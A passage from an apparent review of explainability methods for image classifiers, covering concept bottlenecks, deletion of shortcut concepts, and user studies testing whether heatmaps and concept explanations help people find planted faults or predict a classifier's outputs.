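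They also examined a network trained only on frontal X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. For all 150 side-view images that it misclassified, "lateral view" was the top concept to remove in the explanation. In a classifier of skin conditions, "dark skin type" was among the three most harmful concepts for 23 of 24 misclassified images of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin. The training data had 24 images of this condition on dark skin and 259 on the lightest skin tones.

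In these cases, the researchers had put the right concept on the list. When they left a planted concept off, the method returned similar concepts or ones that often occur with it. These could still be a useful hint, but the engineer would need an X-ray that her network gets wrong and a "tag" concept, or something close to it, on her list.

### Reports that name the bias in words

Newer systems use language models to suggest the concepts. One of them, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025), needs only the trained classifier. It adjusts the words of a prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. GPT-4o mini then captions 50 of these pictures, and a second copy of the model uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's likely biases.

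To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One learned from balanced data, and the other from data in which men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older one. The reports seemed accurate and clear to people who rated them, with an average score of 4.0 out of 5, but the researchers had told these people about the biases in the data beforehand. A harder test would be to ask readers which of the two classifiers was biased.

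A second experiment tested whether DEXTER's words could help repair a classifier. CLIP sorted the training images into groups by comparing them with the words, and the researchers then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.5% on Waterbirds and 91.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training. The same method reached 89.9% and 90.0% with the true group labels, so the words identified the groups about as well as human labels did. Unlike DEXTER's search for shortcuts, which needs no data, this repair requires the training images.

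*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that tests which attributes a classifier relies on. It proposes an attribute, tests it on images that it generates or edits, and writes a conclusion. It then generates new images with and without the attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

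The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models. Each combined an object detector with a rule that lowered the score when some attribute was missing. For example, a bird detector might respond less strongly to birds away from a beach. When the attribute had a strong effect, a language model judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a rival method's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

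SAIA did worse when either of two attributes was enough for a high score. It identified both in one of five such models, probably because it stopped after finding the first, compared with four of five models that needed both attributes at once. The either-or case is more worrying for the engineer. If her network predicts arthritis from either bone spurs or the tag, an agent might confirm the bone spurs and stop before finding the tag.

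Both systems also depend on image generators, which may not produce realistic X-rays with hospital tags. SAIA was weaker on dependencies that ran against common associations. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to biases in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may do better.

### Deleting concepts from a bottleneck

In a bottleneck with a linear label predictor, setting a concept's weight to zero looks like a simple way to remove a named shortcut. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this with post-hoc bottleneck models in ten scenarios. In one, every table in the training images appeared with a dog, and the test images showed tables without dogs. Removing the known shortcut raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%.

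Accuracy rose further, to 75.0%, when the remaining weights were also enlarged to keep the total the same. Retraining on images from the test setting gave 85.9% accuracy. Both kinds of deletion helped less in the hybrid version, whose second predictor could still use the dog.

A small example shows why the rescaling helps. Suppose a model recognises waterbirds by "water", with weight 3, and "webbed feet", with weight 1, then adds a constant of −2. A positive total means "waterbird". A waterbird on water has a value of 1 for both concepts, so its total is 2. Deleting "water" lowers the total to −1, and the model now classifies the bird as a landbird. Raising the weight of "webbed feet" from 1 to 4 restores the total to 2.

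In a second experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose the concepts to delete. For each of nine models, they saw the task and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They did not know the shortcut and could not see the effect of their choices. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

| What was changed | Accuracy on the affected class |
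|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% |
| Random concepts deleted | 60.4% |
| Concepts chosen by users deleted | 71.9% |
| Best concepts deleted, chosen with the test images | 74.0% |
| Model retrained on images from the test setting | 82.4% |

All 30 participants improved accuracy on average across scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario. This is good evidence that people can recognise a shortcut in a short list of concepts. However, these shortcuts were easy to recognise, such as using the presence of a cat to identify a keyboard. The scores also cover only the affected class, so they do not show whether the edits reduced accuracy on other classes.

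Enouen and Galhotra counted all the groups and got less favourable results. Six users edited two kinds of model, a post-hoc bottleneck and PIP-Net, by deleting concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. PIP-Net's concepts are typical image patches without names.

| Worst-group accuracy | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
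| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the same data | 72.5% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used MetaShift, an image collection. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that deleting concepts harmed the post-hoc models because these had only 10 to 30 concepts and made little use of the relevant ones. PIP-Net had 100 to 200, so more remained after the deletions.

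*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that deleting the background concepts from one Waterbirds model raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 23.2 points over land and by 53.2 points over water. With retraining, the bird concepts were enough for good accuracy in all groups, so the problem was the weights left after the deletion.

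Retraining on the original data has its own problem, because the background still predicts the label there. After users had deleted concepts such as "lake" and "forest", Enouen and Galhotra's post-hoc model learned to rely on "water" and "bamboo". Their own method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It uses the values of the deleted concepts as estimates of each image's background and gives every image the weight

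u = η / (1 − η).

The method shuffles the labels in a copy of the data, which breaks their link with the background, and trains a classifier to tell the copy from the original. η is the estimated probability that an image's background and label come from the shuffled copy. In Waterbirds, with equal numbers of both bird types, waterbirds on land would make up 2.5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled data, which gives them an η of 0.25 / 0.275, or about 0.91, and a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water would make up 47.5% and 25%, which gives them a weight of about 0.53. Each image of a waterbird on land therefore counts about 19 times as much in retraining as one of a waterbird on water.

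CBDebug also blends pictures of deleted concepts into images with low weights, such as bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. The blending did not always help. Reweighting alone reached 55.6% on Waterbirds with the post-hoc model, slightly more than the full method, and results varied widely between runs.

A language model can replace users in choosing which concepts to delete. With the model's choices, deletion alone lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, while CBDebug raised it to 58.3%. On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. So people and language models could both identify unwanted concepts, but the benefit depended mostly on the steps after deletion.

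### Copied shortcuts with acceptable names

All these repairs assume that a shortcut can be recognized by its name. This assumption can fail in AnyBottle, whose bottleneck tends to reproduce the shortcuts of the classifier it imitates. Stammer and colleagues point out that a concept can have a fitting name and still track a spurious correlation.

For example, the original classifier might recognise waterbirds by the water. AnyBottle could select a feature that responds to both webbed feet and the ripples around them. If the naming agent calls it "webbed feet", a reviewer would have good reason to keep it. Both models could then misclassify a waterbird in a forest, so high agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

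Stammer and colleagues expect that a short list of concepts will make shortcuts easier for people to spot, but they did not test this. The list would help most when a concept's name makes the shortcut obvious, such as "lake". For a concept named "webbed feet", the reviewer would have to look at the images that activate the feature, or test it on birds whose feet are hidden. Testing the model on waterbirds photographed on land would reveal the shortcut without relying on names, but only if someone thought to collect such images.

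## Experiments in which people look for a planted fault

In the deletion tests above, people picked shortcuts from a short list of concepts. Someone inspecting a finished classifier usually has no such list and must first decide whether anything is wrong. Several experiments imitate this situation by giving people explanations of a classifier with a planted fault.

The results depend heavily on whether people already suspect the fault. The fault is called known if they do, for instance because the experimenters have mentioned hospital tags, and unknown if they do not. The engineer with the knee X-rays faces an unknown fault, while researchers who demonstrate a method on a shortcut they planted themselves face a known one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this difference is why explanations look effective in many demonstrations but often fail in user studies.

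### Heatmaps of pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues included such an experiment in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of some of them. They trained four networks on versions of this data. In one version the captions always named the right class, and in the others random words replaced some or all of them. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. The more a network relied on captions, the worse it should do on these pictures, so its accuracy on each class showed approximately how much it relied on them. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

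Fifty online workers then judged saliency maps from two of the networks, the one with reliable captions and the one with random captions. Each worker did six tasks about a single network, covering the three classes and two saliency methods. The methods were Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps and rated, on a 10-point scale, how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

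Workers who saw the saliency maps correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs and the network with reliable captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. Whenever one saliency method led them to the right answer, the other did not.

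This is a poor result, because the task was fairly easy. The caption occupied its own strip of the image, and the workers were told in the questions to consider it. But they had to compare by eye the brightness of a line of text with that of a whole object, which is harder than noticing that a tag is highlighted.

Kim and colleagues contrast the 52% with TCAV, whose scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed the approximate right answers. They compared the scores with those answers directly and do not report showing the scores to anyone. The later chapter by Yeh and colleagues, which Been Kim co-wrote, says that people "almost always" identified the right source when given TCAV scores. The original paper describes no such group, so this claim can't count as a result of the experiment. The chapter also says that one of the two networks depended on the text, although for cabs both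 relied mainly on the picture.

People would probably have done well with the scores, since they only needed to see which of two numbers was larger. But that would have been little evidence that the scores help people find unknown faults, because the researchers had already chosen the caption as a concept to test.

### Recommending a model for sale

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 participants to judge a whole model. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

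One model was sound. The others had a background shortcut, wrong labels in the training data, a top layer reset to random values, or test pictures of breeds that the model had never learned. The paper gives these median ratings:

| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

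Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions. This clearly holds for the wrong labels, the reset layer and the unknown breeds, where participants rejected the model because they saw wrong answers. For the shortcut, however, most participants with each saliency method said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the model.

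The maps probably raised doubts about the shortcut, but many people who had doubts still did not reject the model. All the reported ratings come from people who saw maps, so it is impossible to tell how much the maps contributed. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may have relied on the predictions because dogs are familiar. An engineer without medical training could not check an arthritis grade in the same way.

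Müller (2024) takes a more favourable view of such results in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. This review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared giving people the maps with giving them no explanation. Of these 47, 55% found that the maps helped, 70% found no effect and 30% found that the maps hindered people. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions.

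Müller found that benefits were most consistent when people looked for bugs or biases. The evidence includes interviews with developers, tests such as one with a classifier that used snow to recognise wolves, and both studies by Adebayo and colleagues, whose own conclusions are much more pessimistic. Müller counts it as a benefit if maps lower people's rating of a faulty model, while Adebayo and colleagues ask whether people reject the model.

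The second standard is more relevant to an engineer deciding whether a hospital may use a network. A lower rating could still be useful if it leads her to investigate further.

Müller also found that, in tasks about the AI's behaviour, maps usually helped more when the prediction was wrong than when it was right. This is less encouraging for people looking for shortcuts, because a network with a shortcut gives mostly right answers on ordinary test images, so users see fewer of the cases in which maps help. The review also counts studies without weighting them by size or quality, and only 53% of the studies reported statistical tests of human performance.

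### What the explanations could reveal

Before involving users, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) measured whether explanations of a faulty network show any sign of the fault. They planted three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They call the tag and stripes visible signals and the blur non-visible, because it is easy to overlook.

The tasks were to estimate age groups from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. Each signal marked a single class, such as "pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays and grade 2 in the knee X-rays.

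To confirm that a network used the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = P(network predicts the marked class with the signal | it predicted another class without the signal).

If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The engineer could run this test only after she suspects the tag.

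They then used three measures of reliability:

1. The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's explanation of an image that contains the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
2. The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations of a faulty and a sound network on images without the signal. A high value means the user gets no warning.
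3. The false alarm measure compares the two networks on images with the signal. A high value means the user may blame a sound network for using it.

For saliency maps, the measures use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

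| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

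The faulty network's heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they did not highlight the blur well. Heatmaps from sound networks also partly highlighted the tag, even though those networks did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, but does not prove a fault.

Guided Backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive gradients back through the network, scored highest on the tag. This may not be a strength, because Adebayo and colleagues had found in their 2020 study that its maps hardly change when the network's upper layers are random. Such maps can't show much of what those layers have learned.

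The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the values for the tag are below 0.4, which is only weak similarity on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. The maps of the sound and faulty networks therefore looked different on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these values that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal.

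This difference would be of little use to the engineer, who has only one network and no fault-free copy to compare it with. The shortcut may not be the cause of the difference either, since two fault-free networks trained separately could also produce different maps. Comparing two such networks would have shown how similar to expect the maps to be.

The researchers ran TCAV on the hand X-rays, using as concepts the planted signals and six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. The scores for the six medical concepts did not differ significantly between the sound and faulty networks, so someone who tested only those concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

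TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps. That advantage depends on the probe images, as Rane and colleagues' experiment with microscope lenses showed.

Automatic discovery does not necessarily solve the problem. ACE looks for concepts among segments of images, so it can find the tag only if its first step separates the tag from its surroundings. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the images that had one and did not work well for the stripes or the blur. They tested only the segmentation, but the later steps of ACE cannot recover a tag that the first step has merged with part of the hand.

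They also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the network was faulty and the test image was tagged, more of the top-ranked training images had the tag. But the user has to choose a tagged image and then notice what the top-ranked images share. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common quality check for this method, even rose when the network used a shortcut.

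All these methods can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if used correctly. For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the score of the class that signal marks. In their knee experiment, that means using tagged X-rays and explaining the score for grade 2. An engineer who looked at untagged knees, or at the score for grade 4, could easily miss the tag.

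### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Of these, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, 97 had some familiarity with the subject and 52 had none. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts. People saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

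| Explanation | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. No explanation led unwarned participants to reject it clearly. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4 whether or not they were warned. They rated the sound model lower when warned, so the warning may have made them more suspicious without helping them identify the faulty model.

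The table also supports part of Müller's more favourable reading. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions. The explanations may have made them more cautious, although a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using the model. Warning people about the shortcut did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad, so it did not help them read the maps.

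Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and warned users' median for the faulty model was only one point lower with TCAV than with SmoothGrad. Their median for the sound model was also one point lower with TCAV, so TCAV did not widen the gap between the two models. The better evidence for TCAV is that its warned users were the only group whose median fell below the middle of the scale.

A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether people found the fault. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that participants in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. If that also happened here, some people who gave ratings of 3 or 4 may have found the shortcut but not considered it serious. To avoid this problem, Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which features a model used.

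### Discovered concepts without names

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Peeky's legs were further in than Stretchy's, but for a narrow range of leg positions the animal could be either. Within this range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the network could learn colour as a shortcut. The shape of the blocks also varied with leg position, but did not help with the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

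The researchers changed one feature at a time to measure which features the trained network used. Changing the legs altered 41.7% of the predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Although the last two figures are close, changes in shape moved the network's score in a consistent direction, while changes in background moved it in random directions. The researchers therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

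Participants saw one of three displays of the same network:

- A grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. This showed only the network's output.
- Counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered step by step until the network's answer changes.
- Five concepts discovered by matrix factorisation. Each concept consisted of example pictures with highlighted regions and had no name.

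The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees, trained them with three videos and paid them a bonus for correct answers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They removed 48 people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings, and analysed the remaining 192. Participants said whether each of the five features was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

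| Correct answers | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid overall, although they made the colour shortcut easier to find. Concepts did much worse than either, and worse than guessing. The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts overall, but the values for the five features average 32.2%.

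Every question had two possible answers, so a score this far below 50% means that the concepts misled people. Of the participants with concepts, 81% must have called the irrelevant background relevant, and more than half called the legs irrelevant, even though the legs define the two animals.

Their comments help explain this. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One wrote that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", which made it impossible to single out the legs. Another noted that when an animal was highlighted, the relevant feature could be its colour, shape or rotation. Saliency maps have the same problem, because they show where a relevant feature is but not what it is.

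The result does not show that discovered concepts fail in general. Sixt and colleagues had expected the concepts to do worse than the grid because the animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The concepts also described the network poorly, correlating with its score at only 0.21 to 0.34. People may therefore have failed because of the display, the concepts themselves, or both. A row labelled "red blocks" might have worked much better if the network had such a concept and the label was correct.

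The grid did surprisingly well for a display without any explanation. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw only predictions did not reject the faulty model. But the grid also showed how certain the network was, which can reveal a feature that shifts borderline cases. Participants were given a list of five features to check, too, so they did not have to think of "colour" themselves.

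Even so, only 59% of participants using the grid found the colour shortcut. Many participants in all three groups reasoned that colour could not matter because both animals came in both colours, and most who reasoned this way missed the shortcut. Real shortcuts often work similarly. For example, a hospital tag can raise the predicted grade without always deciding it.

The counterfactuals slightly changed the irrelevant background as well as the legs, and 12 participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. The background changed by only 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the legs on the same scale. An explanation can therefore show the right feature clearly and still lead people to suspect an irrelevant one.

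### Repeated backgrounds in concept images

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested a different way of showing unnamed concepts. Their 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Five other photographs then served as the explanation. According to the instructions, these five activated the AI in a similar way, so anything they shared with the first photograph suggested what the AI had used.

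The researchers varied four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. Each feature matched the first photograph in either all five concept images or only two or three. If the background matched in all five, this suggested that the AI relied on it, which would be a fault. Over 128 trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

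| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher when it kept the three relevant features. Their ratings differed only slightly, and not significantly, between same and varied backgrounds, although they should have been lower when the background stayed the same. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for the two kinds of background differed by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred varied ones.

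When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same than if it changed too. This combination should have worried them most, because it suggests that the AI relies on the location instead of the danger.

The instruction video had warned participants that the AI might fail on other images if the concept images were too similar. This general warning was not enough, at least when people had to apply it to several features at once. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, which was which features matter for danger. They would then have ignored the background, which is irrelevant to danger, even though the AI's reliance on it was the fault.

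It is unclear from the ratings whether participants overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and did not mind. Asking them what the AI had used would have distinguished the two. The participants were also not experts in railways or AI, and none of them saw heatmaps or named concepts for comparison. However, the backgrounds repeated exactly, which should have made the fault easier to notice than a real network's bias toward, for example, sunny weather.

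### Named, visible and suspected

The studies disagree less once one considers what the explanation named and what people already suspected. All the faults in this table were visible:

| Study | Explanation | Named concepts | What people knew in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Heatmaps | No | The questions mentioned captions | 52% correct, close to guessing |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Heatmaps | No | Possible shortcuts | No clear rejection |
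| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | TCAV scores | Yes | Possible shortcuts | Rejection |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | TCAV scores | Yes | Nothing | No clear rejection |
| Sixt and colleagues | Highlighted regions | No | A list of five features | 32% correct, worse than guessing |
| Müller and Klausing | Example images | No | A general warning about similarity | No penalty for the fault |

The one clear success came when people had a named concept, a visible signal and a warning. TCAV missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it, which shows why visibility matters. Heatmap users who suspected a fault but had no named concept did not clearly succeed, nor did TCAV users who had named concepts but no warning. This pattern rests on one group in one study, so it is a plausible explanation of the results rather than an established rule.

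The editing experiments from the previous section fit the pattern, because their participants had a lot of help. Enouen and Galhotra told users that the models relied on shortcuts and gave them an example. For the post-hoc bottleneck, they even told users that they had added possibly spurious concepts to the list, so users only had to mark the ones that looked irrelevant. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not reveal the shortcut, but their participants also knew that they had to delete concepts.

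A list of concept names can thus partly replace the user's suspicion of a fault. Someone who has never thought of hospital tags may still recognise "hospital tag" as a fault when she reads it. But somebody or something has to put that name on the list, and with TCAV the user has to do it.

Müller cites six publications and concludes that combining heatmaps with concepts was more helpful than standard heatmaps in every study that compared the two. Two of the six give weaker support for this conclusion, because Kim and colleagues do not report showing TCAV scores to their participants, and Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV and heatmaps separately.

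None of the five experiments compared heatmaps with named, automatically discovered concepts among people who did not know what to look for, though that comparison would come closest to the engineer's situation. To be informative, it would need to include fault-free networks as well as faulty ones, and to ask people which feature the network uses, not only whether they would recommend it.

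## Experiments in which people learn to predict a classifier

The participants in the previous section rated a model or said which features it used. In another common design, people study some of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on new images. Someone who understands the classifier's rule should be able to apply it to those images. Researchers call this measure simulatability.

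The classifier's own output counts as the right answer, even when the classifier is wrong. If a network classifies a husky in the snow as a wolf, participants have to answer "wolf". *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) includes such a test with birds. It scores people's predictions of the model's answer separately from their ability to pick the true class, because they can do either without the other.

The design needs no planted fault and works with any kind of explanation, but it requires two precautions. Experimenters usually hide the explanations during the test because an explanation can give away the answer. If heatmaps always marked the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other, people could predict perfectly without learning anything about the classifier's reasons. Experimenters also often include many of the classifier's mistakes, because when a classifier is usually right,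 people can predict its answer from their own knowledge by naming the animal in the picture.

Language models that stand in for human participants have a similar weakness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which used text classifiers, warns that these language models can bypass the explanations. One version of its test instructed the language model to reproduce the classifier's output even when its own answer would otherwise differ.

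Predicting a classifier's answers is also a different task from identifying its fault. The two tasks are nearly the same when the fault affects many images, since anyone who notices that a network relies on snow can predict most of its answers. But knowing about a shortcut that changes 3% of the predictions can raise a person's accuracy by at most three percentage points. The engineer's network grades most knees correctly, so a radiologist could predict nearly all its grades without knowing about the hospital tag.

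### Heatmaps in the prediction test

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, and the others 55.1%. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps helped people notice some of the features the network used, but this did little to improve their predictions for new images.

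Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built a larger benchmark with 1,150 online workers, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each person went through the following steps:

1. Study five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation for each.
2. Predict the network's output on seven new images without explanations. The five studied examples stay available, so memory matters less.
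3. Repeat both steps twice with other images.

Six groups saw different kinds of saliency map and one saw no explanations. A control group saw maps computed from the image without the network, to test whether highlighting of any kind makes people more attentive.

There were three tasks. In the first, the network had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves. Shape does not separate these families, so people had to discover subtler features such as veins. In the third, a ResNet50 often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and people had to work out when. In the animal tasks, half of the network's predictions were wrong, so people who simply named the animal correctly would score 50%.

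The benchmark's utility score is

utility = (accuracy of people who studied explanations) / (accuracy of people who did not).

On the husky task, people without explanations got 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% right in the three tests, an average of 61.6%. With Grad-CAM they got 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, an average of 82.5%. The utility of Grad-CAM is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. Utility scores are hard to compare across tasks because perfect predictions would give 1.62 on huskies but 1.33 on leaves, where people without explanations got 75.2% right.

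On huskies, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or occlusion (which covers parts of the image and measures the effect) than with no explanation. On leaves, they did significantly better with simple gradient maps, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. No method helped on foxes. The control maps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the gains did not come from highlighting alone.

The best method seems to depend on the size of the features. Simple gradient maps scored only 1.06 on huskies, where they broke the background into noisy specks. But they were among the best on leaves, where fine detail mattered. Grad-CAM's coarse maps showed the opposite pattern.

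Colin and colleagues found that neither the complexity of the maps nor their faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, explained why they failed on foxes. Across the other two tasks, the more faithful maps were, if anything, less useful. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and for foxes they looked much alike with every method. Colin and colleagues therefore suggested that people need to know what the network detects in a region as well as which regions it relies on.

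### Concepts compared with heatmaps

CRAFT was meant to supply this missing information. Fel and colleagues tested it and ACE on the same benchmark, which makes this the most direct comparison of concepts with heatmaps. One group saw CRAFT's concepts as example crops, together with maps of where each concept appeared in the image. Another group saw only the crops. These are the utility scores:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
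|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky images, people shown the full CRAFT explanation predicted the classifier's output correctly 94.5% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than people shown Grad-CAM. On the leaf images, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only about one percentage point, or a quarter of a question out of 21.

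The concept and heatmap groups were in different experiments. The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation come from Colin and colleagues, while Fel and colleagues recruited new workers for ACE and CRAFT under slightly different entry requirements. Differences between the workers could easily account for the lead on leaves, though probably not for all of the lead on huskies. Fel and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no statistical test with these scores. The groups were also small. On huskies, there were 32 people for CRAFT, 22 for ACE and 22 for the concepts alone, which adds up to 76, although the paper gives a total of 84.

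On huskies, average accuracy was 61.6% without explanations, 82.5% with Grad-CAM, 84.8% with concepts alone and 94.5% with concepts and maps. The concept crops alone therefore worked about as well as Grad-CAM, and the clear advantage came from combining crops with heatmaps. ACE also showed people concepts but scored only 1.15, so it matters which concepts a method finds.

Part of the benefit may have come from seeing more pictures, because the crops can come from images outside the five training examples. The crops were also not labelled, so people had to recognise each concept themselves, which is easier for snow than for a leaf vein.

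The fox results count against the idea that people only lacked the "what". People were right 52.2% of the time with CRAFT and 47.0% with ACE, compared with 59.9% without any explanation. Accuracy with CRAFT fell from 56.5% in the first test to 49.4% in the last. The network's confusion of the two foxes may not follow a rule that people can learn from 15 examples, or the concepts may describe foxes in general without distinguishing the two species.

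In his thesis, Fel writes that heatmaps can identify biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones, and gives this as a reason to develop concept methods. In this benchmark, however, CRAFT helped most with the simple bias, where heatmaps already worked, and did not help with the complex failures.

### A second test of CRAFT

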